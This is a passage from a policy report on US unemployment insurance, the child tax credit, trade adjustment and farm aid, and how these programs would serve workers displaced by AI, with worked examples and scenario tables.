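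In June 2021, 22 states ended all the federal unemployment programs early, mostly because employers complained that they couldn't find workers. Over 2 million people lost their benefits entirely and over 1 million lost $300 a week, according to an early draft of *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021). The 2022 version used bank data to follow 16,253 people who had been drawing benefits that April. By early September, the share receiving unemployment insurance had fallen by 36.3 percentage points more in the states that stopped paying than in the others, while the share with a job had risen by only 6.8 points more. For every 100 people who lost benefits, about 19 more were working. One of the researchers told Harvard Magazine (*Why Aid Cuts Didn't End Worker Shortages*) that workers earned one extra dollar for every seven they lost.

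*Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Increase Unemployment?* (Holzer, Hubbard and Strain, 2023) is less favorable to the benefits. Using the government's monthly household survey, it found that after states ended the programs early, the rate at which unemployed people of prime working age moved into jobs rose by around two-thirds. The two findings are compatible, because a faster flow into work can still leave most of those who lost benefits with neither pay nor benefits. NBER's summary of the paper, *COVID-19 Unemployment Benefits Slowed Return to Work*, notes that more people in those states also reported trouble paying household expenses.

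Benefits also protected people from some of the harm of losing a job. *Association Between Receipt of Unemployment Insurance and Food Insecurity* (Raifman, Bor and Venkataramani, 2021) found that among 1,119 adults who lost work during the pandemic, those who received UI had a 35% lower rate of food insecurity, though recipients may also have differed from non-recipients in other ways. A separate survey study, *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion*, found that displaced workers whose benefits fully replaced their pay reported similar health to workers who kept their jobs.

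The most striking change was in child poverty. Under the Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts tax credits and government benefits as income, the child poverty rate was 12.6% in 2019, 9.7% in 2020, 5.2% in 2021 and 12.4% in 2022. The child credit and its expiry explain only part of this fall and rise, though they are often given as the cause. The Bureau estimated that the credit kept about 2.9 million children, or around 4% of all children, out of poverty in 2021. Losing the whole credit would therefore account for a little over half of the seven-point rise in 2022, and part of it still existed that year. The end of the checks and high inflation explain much of the rest.

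### How each payment ended

The $600 supplement ended in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, because Congress couldn't agree on what should follow. Democrats wanted to keep it and some Republicans wanted $400. Weekly benefits for a Nevadan who had earned $1,000 a week fell from $1,069 to $469. President Trump then ordered a temporary $300 payment from disaster relief funds, which covered six weeks and mostly arrived after those weeks had passed. Congress restored the supplement at $300 at the end of December.

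Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the extra weeks of UI and that supplement all ended in early September 2021. Congress had set the end dates in March, in the American Rescue Plan, without knowing what the job market would be like by September. Up to that month, at least three times as many people were claiming benefits as before the pandemic.

The enlarged child credit was due to last one year. In November 2021 the House passed a bill to extend it for another, but the Senate was evenly split and every Republican there opposed the bill, so it needed the vote of every member of the Democratic caucus. A few days after the last monthly payment, Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, announced that he would vote no. He worried about inflation and the bill's cost, and he wanted to require parents to work to get the credit. Russell Long had made the same demand of Nixon's plan fifty years earlier.

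The monthly payments were popular, but parents had received only six of them, and polls found less support for making the larger credit permanent, which would have cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The deadline also gave opponents a large advantage, since supporters needed 50 votes in the Senate to keep the larger credit and opponents only had to wait. In 2024 the House passed a much smaller expansion by 357 votes to 70, but it failed in the Senate. The 2025 tax law raised the maximum credit to $2,200 per child and tied it to inflation, but a parent without earnings still gets nothing.

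### What was left

Congress made no lasting change to who can get UI, how much it pays or for how long. Neither the Build Back Better bill, which contained the child credit, nor the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 included improvements to UI, according to the Niskanen Center. In 2023 the Labor Department called for a permanent version of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance in the same report that gave the program's error rate as 35.9%, according to AEI's *Despite Staggering Improper Payments, New Labor Department Report Calls for Reviving Pandemic* (2023). States also went back to their old rules. North Carolina, for example, temporarily extended its benefits to 26 weeks but had shortened them again by January 2022, according to Whittaker and Isaacs's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits* (2022).

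The American Rescue Plan included $2 billion to improve UI, including fraud prevention and faster payments, as Isaacs and Whittaker (2021) describe in *Unemployment Insurance*. By July 2023 the Labor Department had allocated about $1.4 billion in grants to states, from this and earlier relief money. States used some of it for identity-checking software and for paying claims faster. But the June 2023 deal that raised the federal debt limit took back hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). This reduced the money for fraud prevention at about the time auditors doubled their estimate of how much fraud had occurred.

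The IRS gained more useful experience, showing that it could pay most of the population in weeks and send monthly payments for 84% of the country's children. But it had no up-to-date estimate of how many people were eligible, and GAO urged it to produce one from available data and use it to target outreach better. A future Congress could use the IRS to pay displaced workers quickly, but only based on last year's income, which would not reflect a layoff last month.

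Fraud also left UI with a worse reputation, which makes it harder to expand. GAO put the system on its list of high-risk programs in 2022, and by late 2023 the Labor Department had not fully carried out 16 of the 26 recommendations GAO had made since 2018. Opponents of a larger UI program can now cite fraud losses of $100 billion or more.

Supporters of larger transfers can reasonably see 2020 as proof that Congress will do in a crisis what it refuses to do in normal times. The CARES Act passed the Senate 96 to 0 and paid adults without earnings, the provision that had sunk Nixon's plan. A more pessimistic reading is that emergency programs end because Congress labels them temporary. What happened in 2021 fits that reading well, but the EITC also began as a one-year measure in a recession, and Congress kept renewing it.

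The EITC was small at first and had support from both parties, whereas the 2021 child credit was expensive and had passed without any Republican votes, so its renewal depended on every Democrat in the Senate. An end date is a danger mainly to expensive programs that only one party supports. A crisis seems to lead Congress to approve large sums without reaching the agreement a program needs to outlast the crisis.

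### The case for automatic triggers

The gap in the second half of 2020 is the best argument for an automatic trigger. The Economic Policy Institute objects that benefit extensions depend on the "political whims of Congress". Unemployment insurance has one automatic trigger, the one for Extended Benefits, but Whittaker and Isaacs write that its threshold is so high that most states don't reach it in most recessions. Congress has therefore created temporary benefits nine times since 1935.

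Dynan and Elmendorf simulated replacing the stimulus Congress passed after 2007 and in 2020 with an automatic payment linked to unemployment. After the financial crisis, support would have lasted longer and unemployment would have fallen faster. After the pandemic, stimulus would have been smaller and, on their preferred assumptions, inflation much lower, with somewhat higher unemployment. They stress that the results are uncertain. In the spring of 2020, the automatic payment would have started later than the stimulus did, because Congress could see businesses closing before the job losses appeared in official statistics.

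Triggers have had little success in Congress so far. Budget rules count a trigger's expected cost as new spending when Congress creates it, whereas an emergency law costs nothing until there is an emergency. Dynan and Elmendorf add that politicians may prefer to act each time so that voters credit them. In 2020 the Treasury printed Trump's name on the paper checks, which would be harder to justify if the payments were automatic.

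### Whether a slow loss of jobs would bring the same response

A trigger also has to match the kind of job loss. One plan in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Improving automatic stabilizers to combat U.S. economic recessions*, by the economist Claudia Sahm, would send out checks when unemployment rises quickly, meaning that its three-month average is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points a year for five years, from 4% to 6%, the trigger would never go off, even though Hall thinks that rise would start a backlash. A trigger based on the level of unemployment would go off eventually, but only after several years of losses.

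Congress might not notice a slow loss either. All nine of its temporary UI programs came during recessions or soon after them. Chinese imports eliminated about a tenth as many jobs between 1999 and 2011 as the country lost in two months of 2020, and Congress never passed an emergency law to deal with those losses. The temporary benefits it created in 2002 responded to the 2001 recession. Furniture workers in North Carolina could claim them on the same terms as anyone else who had run out of UI, but the benefits ended while imports were still closing factories.

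A recession could come while AI is displacing workers, and employers might use it to cut jobs they had already planned to automate. Congress would then probably pass a large relief package that covered displaced workers along with everyone else. But the payments would end when most people were back at work, as they did in 2021. The pandemic's emergency unemployment programs lasted about 18 months, while Davis and von Wachter measured displaced workers' earnings losses over 20 years.

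## Whether the name of a program changes who supports it

Congress rejected Nixon's guaranteed income as welfare and then passed a smaller payment as tax relief. Some supporters of aid for AI job losses hope that a word such as "work", "insurance" or "dividend" will similarly help their proposals pass. But a program with a new name usually also has different recipients and pays them differently, so it is hard to tell how much the name alone affected support.

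### Spending that looks like a tax cut

Howard (1997), in *The Hidden Welfare State*, studied "tax expenditures", the credits, deductions and exemptions through which the government gives up revenue to serve a policy purpose. Suppose two families each earn $75,000, but one rents and the other has a mortgage. The owners deduct their mortgage interest and pay less tax. The government could get the same result by taxing both families equally and mailing the owners a check, as Howard explains in *Tax Expenditures*, but the check would look like spending.

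Tax expenditures are also easier to keep than ordinary programs. Tax-writing committees design them, they need no yearly vote on funding, and Congress rarely repeals them. Neither Alaska's dividend nor Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had these protections.

Most of this hidden spending goes to people who are doing well. Howard put the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) at about 5% of the total in 2012. A deduction also loses value when a family's income falls. In one of his examples, $10,000 of mortgage interest saves a family $3,300 in the 33% tax bracket but $1,500 in the 15% bracket, where it might be because one partner has lost a job. Only a refundable credit avoids this problem for a displaced worker.

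Survey experiments that Christopher Faricy and Christopher Ellis reported in 2014 suggest that people look more favorably on a social benefit when it is described as a tax break than when it is described as direct spending. In *The Other Side of the Coin* (2022), Ellis and Faricy calculate that tax subsidies make up nearly 40% of American social welfare spending.

The word "welfare" lowers support even more. Since the 1980s the General Social Survey, a national poll, has asked some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others the same question about "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith, who helped run the survey, found that support for more spending was about 40 percentage points higher when the question said "assistance to the poor".

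That gap overstates what a new name could do for an existing program. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris showed in 2013 that people who hear "assistance to the poor" think of different programs than people who hear "welfare", such as soup kitchens and homeless shelters. Some of the 40 points therefore reflect which programs people had in mind. Renaming a cash payment to people without jobs would probably win over fewer people than the gap suggests, because opponents would soon point out who receives it.

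### What recipients don't notice

Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist at Cornell, calls hidden benefits the "submerged state". She told the Russell Sage Foundation that people can easily miss the government's role in them and assume that only the market is involved.

In a 2008 survey, interviewers first asked people whether they had ever used "a government social program", and 57% said no. The interviewers then asked about 21 specific programs, and 96% of the people who had said no had used at least one (Mettler and Koch, *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, 2012). The table shows the share of users of particular programs who had answered no, using Mettler's figures as reprinted in Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011).

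| Program | Users who said they had never used a government social program |
|---|---|
| Tax-free college savings accounts | 64.3% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | 60.0% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | 47.1% |
| Social Security retirement and survivors' benefits | 44.1% |
| Unemployment insurance | 43.0% |
| Social Security disability benefits | 28.7% |
| Welfare or public assistance | 27.4% |
| Food stamps | 25.4% |

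Mettler and Koch conclude that using direct programs makes people aware of the government's role, while using benefits that come through the tax code or private organizations does not. In the table, however, unemployment insurance (UI), which states pay directly, is only four points below the EITC, and the wide gap is between these two and programs for the poor.

Visibility therefore can't be the whole explanation. The question may also measure what people think a "social program" is. Mettler and Koch consider whether people associate the phrase with recipients they look down on, and whether they see their own benefits as earned. Someone who drew UI after 20 years at one company could easily see it that way. Washington Monthly's *Middle class welfare state is invisible by design* (2012) adds that people most readily recognize programs they have to apply for at a government office, such as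 food stamps.

People who don't know they receive a benefit have no reason to defend it. In the same survey, people who had used visible programs such as UI were significantly more likely than people who had used hidden ones to say that they paid their fair share of taxes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). The 2009 stimulus law created one such hidden benefit, a tax credit of up to $400 a year that most workers received as slightly larger paychecks. A year later, a CBS News and New York Times poll found that only 12% of Americans thought the Obama administration had cut taxes for most people. The credit expired at the end of 2010, and Congress replaced it with a different tax cut.

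The EITC has lasted for half a century even though nearly half of its users in the survey didn't count it as a social program. Hidden spending can survive without grateful recipients if people inside government protect it, but building mass support for expanding it is difficult.

A visible program can create opponents as well as supporters. Food stamps spread across the country gradually during the 1960s and 1970s, so researchers can compare people who lived through the program's arrival with people who didn't. Avenancio Leon, Howard and Mullins (2026), in *Dissecting Racial Politicization*, found that white people exposed to the rollout were more likely to be registered Republicans in 2020, while Black and Hispanic people exposed to it moved away from the Republicans. Some of the politicians who preferred to deliver aid through the tax code may have been trying to avoid this reaction.

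### Whether trade aid changed votes

The name Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) made clear to workers that the government was compensating them for jobs lost to trade. If the name helped politically, places that received the aid should have been less angry about trade.

Yotam Margalit tested this with the program's petitions, which record where workers blamed foreign competition for their layoffs. The petitions he used numbered 22,287 and covered 2.1 million workers between 1996 and 2004, according to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a press release from his publisher. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), he compared the petitions with the change in George W. Bush's vote share in each county between 2000 and 2004. After allowing for unemployment, income and other differences, he found that job losses from foreign competition hurt Bush more than other job losses did.

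Nationally, job losses had a small effect, reducing support for Bush by about 0.2 percentage points, or one vote for every seven jobs lost. The reduction was more than four points in the hardest-hit counties, and in Wisconsin, which Bush narrowly lost, it was larger than the swing he needed to win (estimates quoted by Good Authority). Bush lost less support where officials had certified a larger share of the workers who applied for aid.

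Two later studies had similar results. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc mapped 25 years of requests by companies and workers for government protection from imports, and found that counties with a record of successful TAA petitions made such requests less often. Equitable Growth reports that rejected petitions had no such effect, which suggests that the aid mattered and not just the act of applying. Ritchie and You (2021), in *Trump and trade*, found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in both the 2016 Republican primaries and the general election in counties where officials had approved more TAA petitions.

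None of these three studies assigned the aid at random. Between 2000 and 2004 officials certified about 90% of petitions from makers of men's clothing but about 50% from makers of metalworking machinery, and towns that make clothing may differ politically from towns that make machinery. Margalit checked whether officials had rejected more petitions from Democratic areas and found that this did not explain his result. Petitions may also be a biased record of job losses, because they depend on what local politicians say about TAA. *Trade Competition and Worker Compensation* argues that legislators' attitudes largely determine how many people in their districts apply.

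Two more recent studies, with less encouraging results, avoid much of this problem by using differences among the investigators who decided petitions, as Hyman did to measure earnings. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, found that between 1990 and 2007 aid reduced votes for incumbents in places that imports had barely touched. They argue that when a neighbor gets TAA, people who had not worried about imports learn that trade is destroying jobs nearby, which people in badly hit places already know.

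Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, studied delays in deciding petitions. In 2009 investigators took an average of 153 days, although the law gave them 40. Some investigators were habitually slower than others, and counties that happened to get slower ones swung more toward Trump in 2016. The effect was larger where unions were active and could spread the news. In surveys, union members in those counties also had less trust in the government, while people outside unions showed no change.

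European evidence shows a similarly small effect. *The electoral consequences of compensation for globalization* estimates that help from the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund lowered the vote for a leading anti-globalization party by 0 to 1.5 points in regions exposed to imports.

Together, the studies suggest that TAA helped supporters of trade a little where losses were heavy and the money came quickly, so Reinsch was slightly too harsh when he wrote that it gained them nothing. The same conditions would apply to an aid program named after AI. In a town where AI had eliminated few jobs, the program's main political effect might be to make people think that AI was taking jobs.

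Naming the cause does bring in one group of supporters. *Compensating the losers*, a study of votes in Congress from 1980 to 2004, found that pro-trade legislators were more likely to vote for TAA spending when they represented more exporters, who gain from open trade and want to reduce opposition to it. The companies that gain from AI might back aid for the same reason, and Anthropic's interest in the idea fits that pattern. These supporters can help pass a bill, but they lose interest once the aid no longer reduces opposition.

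### Farmers got paid without proving harm

In July 2018 China answered Trump's tariffs with its own on American soybeans and nearly all other farm goods. Within three weeks the Agriculture Department announced up to $12 billion in help for farmers. Most of it went out through the Market Facilitation Program, which began taking applications on September 4. Trump didn't need a vote in Congress because the money came from the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government-owned company created during the New Deal that can borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury.

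The department estimated how much the tariffs would reduce the value of each crop's exports, divided that sum by national production and paid farmers the resulting amount for every bushel they harvested. The rate was $1.65 for soybeans and one cent for corn. A farmer with 250 acres of each, growing 50 bushels of soybeans and 200 of corn per acre, would have received $20,625 for the soybeans and $500 for the corn. The payment did not depend on whether that farmer had sold less or received a lower price. The formula overpaid growers of soybeans, sorghum and cotton and underpaid corn growers.

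The department ran the program again in 2019 with a single rate per acre in each county, and the two rounds cost about $23 billion. In December 2025, during another trade dispute, the Trump administration announced a further $12 billion from the same source. Up to $11 billion of that was for "Farmer Bridge Assistance", a flat payment of $44.36 per acre planted with corn and $30.88 per acre planted with soybeans. The same farm would get $18,810.

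Factory workers could lose their jobs in the same trade war, and the federal aid for them worked very differently.

| | Grower under the 2018 program | Factory worker under TAA in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to show harm | Nobody; the department estimated it for each crop | An investigator, for each group of layoffs |
| Losses from other countries' tariffs | Covered | Not covered, unless imports or a move abroad also played a part |
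| What the person had to do | Report the harvest | Win certification, claim individually, and usually train |
| When cash began | After the harvest | After state unemployment benefits ran out |
| Federal cost | About $23 billion for 2018 and 2019 together | Less than $1 billion a year |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because farmers are mostly self-employed and can't claim ordinary UI, and a fall in prices can wipe out a year's profit. But a worker laid off from a farm machinery plant because farmers had stopped buying had also lost income to China's tariffs, and could not get TAA on that ground.

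Farm payments called "market facilitation" and "bridge assistance" don't sound like welfare, and some conservatives think it is hypocritical to treat them differently. A commentary in The Dispatch accuses Republicans of preaching self-reliance to poor families while explaining why their own voters' bailouts are different. The name probably helped farmers less than three advantages that displaced workers lack. Farmers have strong lobbies and many senators representing them, the Agriculture Department has a standing fund it can spend without a new law, and its local offices already keep records of what each farm grows. When Trump wanted to pay the unemployed without Congress in 2020, he could use only disaster money.

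AAEA's *Did the Distribution of Ad Hoc Farm Payments Affect the 2020 Presidential Election?* summarizes research by four agricultural economists, who estimated that trade and pandemic payments to farmers won Trump and his party about 677,500 votes in 2020. That was less than 1% of Trump's total, at a cost of about $66,000 a vote.

Beyer (2022) reports in *The Federal Government Pays Farmers. That Doesn't Mean Farmers Are Fans* that farmers who received larger federal payments did not think better of the federal government. Jake Jares, Neil Malhotra and Sarah Anzia used federal payment records to find recipients and surveyed about 1,000 of them. Among those who wanted the amount of farm aid to change, twice as many wanted less as wanted more.

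In the survey, liberal and moderate farmers were more likely to support the Market Facilitation Program if it had paid them, while conservatives supported it whether it had paid them or not. For conservatives, the fact that it was Trump's program seems to have mattered more than the money. Only about one in forty of the recipients the researchers selected answered the survey, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence on party loyalty.

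Tariffs may have won more political support than compensation did. *Help for the Heartland?*, by David Autor and colleagues, found that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, that foreign retaliation cost jobs, mainly in farming, and that the farm payments made up for only part of the loss. Voters in protected areas still became more likely to support Republicans. Many of them lived in places that had lost jobs to China in earlier decades, and they seem to have valued someone taking their side.

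### What Americans want for workers displaced by AI

Polls about automation show the same support for protection. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to imagine that machines could do most human jobs. In that scenario, 85% favored limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work, 60% favored a guaranteed income that met everyone's basic needs, and 58% favored a national service program that would pay people to do work even if machines could do it faster or more cheaply. Republicans and Democrats supported limiting machines about equally, but 77% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favored the guaranteed income.

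Cash looks much less popular in the Blue Rose Research poll, where 54% chose good-paying jobs and 17% chose income support, than in the Pew poll. The polls are years apart, but much of the difference must come from the form of the question. Pew let people approve of everything, and its question did not mention taxes. Blue Rose made them choose, so people who preferred jobs but would happily accept payments too counted only toward jobs. Neither poll measures how many people would vote against a candidate for offering cash.

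The wording also doesn't specify what people would do all day or who would pay them, which is the hardest part of a jobs program. Casar and Sperling can fairly cite the 54% as a sign that work is an attractive goal, but not as evidence that voters want a federal agency to hire 20 million people. Someone who wanted lower business taxes could have chosen the same answer.

An experiment by the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, published in 2020, shows that the stated cause of a layoff affects which response people support. Participants read about a factory closing, with the reason varied: new technology, falling demand, bad management or moving production abroad. They could then choose no government action, financial help for the workers or limits on imports. Support for action generally rose sharply, but mostly for import limits, especially when the work had gone to a poorer country.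 Bad management was the only cause that increased support for financial help for the workers.

The result suggests that AI layoffs may not create demand for income support on their own. People seemed more willing to compensate workers when someone in charge was at fault, so a layoff that voters blame on an executive's choice might win more support for payments than one they blame on progress. That is a guess from one experiment, which predates today's AI. Baobao Zhang likewise found in 2019 that telling people about the threat of automation barely changed the policies they wanted.

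More recent evidence shows that opinion on AI has not settled. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that many people fear losing their jobs to AI, though a majority seems optimistic about its overall effect. It also finds that answers vary between cohorts and with how the question is framed. Andy Hall's essay for Free Systems cites a Fox News poll from April 2026, months before the midterm elections, in which at most 1% of voters named AI as the country's most important issue.

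Hall also finds that the parties agree mainly when the question is vague. Both favor "regulation" of AI in the abstract, but when pollsters ask about particular economic policies, Democrats want considerably more intervention than Republicans do. Bills in state legislatures divide in a similar way, with Democrats mostly seeking to restrict how employers use AI to watch, hire and fire people, and Republicans preferring to collect data on job losses and plan for training. Hall expects the gap to widen once the parties start arguing over specific plans.

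## What job losses from AI look like and which programs would miss them

A plan to support workers displaced by AI has to fit the way AI takes jobs away. The clearest change so far is that employers hire fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do. AI hasn't led to mass layoffs so far. US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

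### Fewer young people hired

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it rose by about 10%. The number in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample.

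Exposed young workers lost or left their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as among other young workers, so the employment gap comes from hiring. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to an AI model, according to a classification of conversations with Claude. Where people mostly use AI for help, employment has held steady or grown. Base pay has barely adjusted, which weakens the case for wage subsidies, since they work best when a job survives at a lower wage.

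France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares hiring and departures in more and less exposed occupations. The data run from January 2019 to March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026). Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% after November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year.

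Departures from permanent jobs fell as well, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Suppose an exposed occupation used to hire 100 young people a month and lose 100. At the French rates it would now hire 72 and lose 77. Its workforce would shrink by only five a month, but 28 fewer young people would find a job there each month. This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

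### What economists still dispute

The main dispute is over how much of this AI caused. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes other research suggesting that working from home makes employers less willing to hire beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations. In a sample of firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The gap is 17.8 points after adjusting for interest rates and 15.2 after adjusting for remote work. Adjusting for education roughly halves it, to 9.1 points, and makes the estimate much less certain. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so the smaller gap could mean either that something other than AI is hurting graduates or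 that AI is hurting them through the jobs they usually take, and the data don't show which.

Part of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) attributes most of that difference to education, health care and public administration. The paper presents its results as early indicators and does not claim to have measured AI's effect.

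Statistics Canada found little evidence in its data that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a general slump. France also had a general slump, with hiring down 7.5% even in the least exposed occupations, but hiring in exposed occupations fell almost four times as much.

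Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 7.4 million Americans were displaced from 2023 to 2025, or about 206,000 a month. Three and a half years of layoffs blamed on AI therefore equal about one month of ordinary displacement.

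That count could be too high or too low. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French treasury, warns that companies sometimes use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so, and companies don't announce the jobs they never advertised. Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI, on average, to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

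### Who would find it hard to move

Many of the workers most exposed to AI are well placed to find other work. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated workers' ability to adapt from their savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets. They found that people in more exposed occupations tend to be better able to adapt. A software developer, for example, usually has savings and lives near other employers.

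About six million workers are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to move to other work. Many of them have clerical or administrative jobs, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In France too, accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the list of the 4.5 million most exposed employees, and nearly 63% of those 4.5 million are women (Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*).

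City Journal's argument that white-collar workers can switch jobs easily therefore holds for many of them but not for a large minority. A program limited to low earners would miss an insurance manager whose pay has fallen by 40%, and one designed for professionals could miss an office clerk.

Exposed jobs are also spread across the country, whereas Chinese imports hit particular towns. Dynan and colleagues expect this to make local downward spirals less likely, but it doesn't help a displaced worker find a job that uses the same skills. The losses are also harder to see when an insurer cuts six people in each of thirty offices than when a plant closes.

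The losses could be permanent for the people affected even if employment recovers. Dynan and colleagues cite research by David Autor and others on the places most exposed to Chinese imports. Employment there generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered those labor markets, and few of those who had lost their jobs found work again. Dynan and colleagues also cite Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska's estimate that technological change accounts for nearly half of the average earnings loss after a layoff, because people who lack the skills for new jobs in their occupation move to lower-paid occupations.

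Contractors are missing from much of this evidence. ADP's records cover employees on a payroll, and the French study counts permanent contracts, so neither would show a freelancer's assignments falling by half.

### Three workers

The three workers below are invented and live in Texas, like those in the earlier examples.

- **A graduate, aged 23,** has spent a year applying for junior analyst jobs without success. The graduate has no children and no earnings.
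- **A claims manager, aged 52,** earned $80,000 at an insurer that cut several managers after software took over routine claims. After 26 weeks the manager finds a job at $48,000, or 60% of the old salary. The manager's children have grown up.
- **A freelance translator** with one young child made a profit of $50,000 a year. Clients have switched to machine translation, and the profit is now $20,000. (Translators are among the most exposed occupations in the French study.)

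The table shows what each would get in the first year. Only unemployment insurance (UI) and the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) exist today. For the others, the table shows what each would get if Congress reopened Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) on its old terms, with AI as a qualifying cause, and created a national dividend.

| | Graduate | Claims manager | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost in the first year | A starting salary | $56,000 | $30,000 |
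| Unemployment insurance | $0; no past wages | $15,730 | $0; self-employed |
| TAA-type income support | $0; no layoff to certify | $0 after taking the new job; up to $62,920 over two years for training instead | $0; no employer |
| Wage insurance | $0; no old wage | $8,000, then $2,000 in the second year | $0; no employer |
| EITC | $0; no earnings, and too young | $0; income too high | $4,427, up from about $820 |
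| $1,000 dividend | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000, plus $1,000 for the child if children qualify |

The manager does best, because these programs were designed for people who had a steady job and lost it. But UI, wage insurance and the dividend together replace only 44% of the first year's loss. In the second year, the manager earns $32,000 less than before and receives $3,000 in support. If the old salary had been $84,000, the new job would have paid $50,400, just over TAA's limit, and wage insurance would have paid nothing.

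The manager would also need certification that AI had contributed to the layoff, which would be hard to prove. For wage insurance, Dynan and colleagues suggest that officials could instead accept evidence of structural change in general, such as a mass layoff, falling employment in the occupation or a large drop in pay at the next job. The manager might qualify on the drop in pay alone, without anyone having to prove AI's role.

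The translator gets help only through the tax system, and only because of the child. The EITC rises by about $3,600, or 12% of the lost income. Without a child the credit would be about $70, and if the work stopped completely it would be zero. A permanent version of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance would have to define when a freelancer is unemployed, which Dynan and colleagues consider difficult. A rule that paid only people with no work would exclude this family, because the translator still has some.

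The graduate would get only the dividend, although the evidence is strongest for this kind of loss. Even a larger check wouldn't replace the experience a first job provides.

Dynan and colleagues explain why employers might offer too few of these jobs. A junior job is partly an apprenticeship, and the employer recovers the cost of training from the simple work the junior does. If AI does that work, the employer gets little back for the training it pays for, and the trained worker may then leave for a competitor. Each employer therefore has a reason to let others do the training. The government could help employers coordinate, or pay part of the cost, as Leicht and Ball propose.

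### How the best fit changes as losses grow

Dynan and colleagues work through four scenarios for the next 30 years without saying how likely each is. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades, then add faster growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital). The last column of the table lists the responses they discuss that best fit each scenario.

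| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136% of GDP | Existing programs, if they keep up with the economy |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126% | More help for low earners, more public services |
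| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | About 126% | Longer UI, wage insurance, training |
| 4. Many jobs go for good | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% | Public jobs, earlier retirement, payments to everyone, public ownership |

In the third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any one time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to imports from China between 2000 and 2007. The claims manager is a typical case. New jobs exist, so wage insurance can top up workers' pay and training can lead to work. UI would need to last longer than 26 weeks, but Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis found that people search harder when their benefits are about to run out. Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest making the extra weeks conditional on training or a similar step toward new work.

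A 6% fall is about 10 million people, and the same manager might never find the job at $48,000. UI would stop after 26 weeks, and wage insurance and the EITC would pay nothing. The paper's other options fit better here. According to the paper, public jobs would have to be mostly in care for children and older people, because construction now needs skilled workers and expensive equipment. The government could also lower the ages for full Social Security benefits and Medicare so that older workers would leave jobs open for others. At 52, the manager would be too young to benefit from that directly and would depend on a public job or a regular payment.

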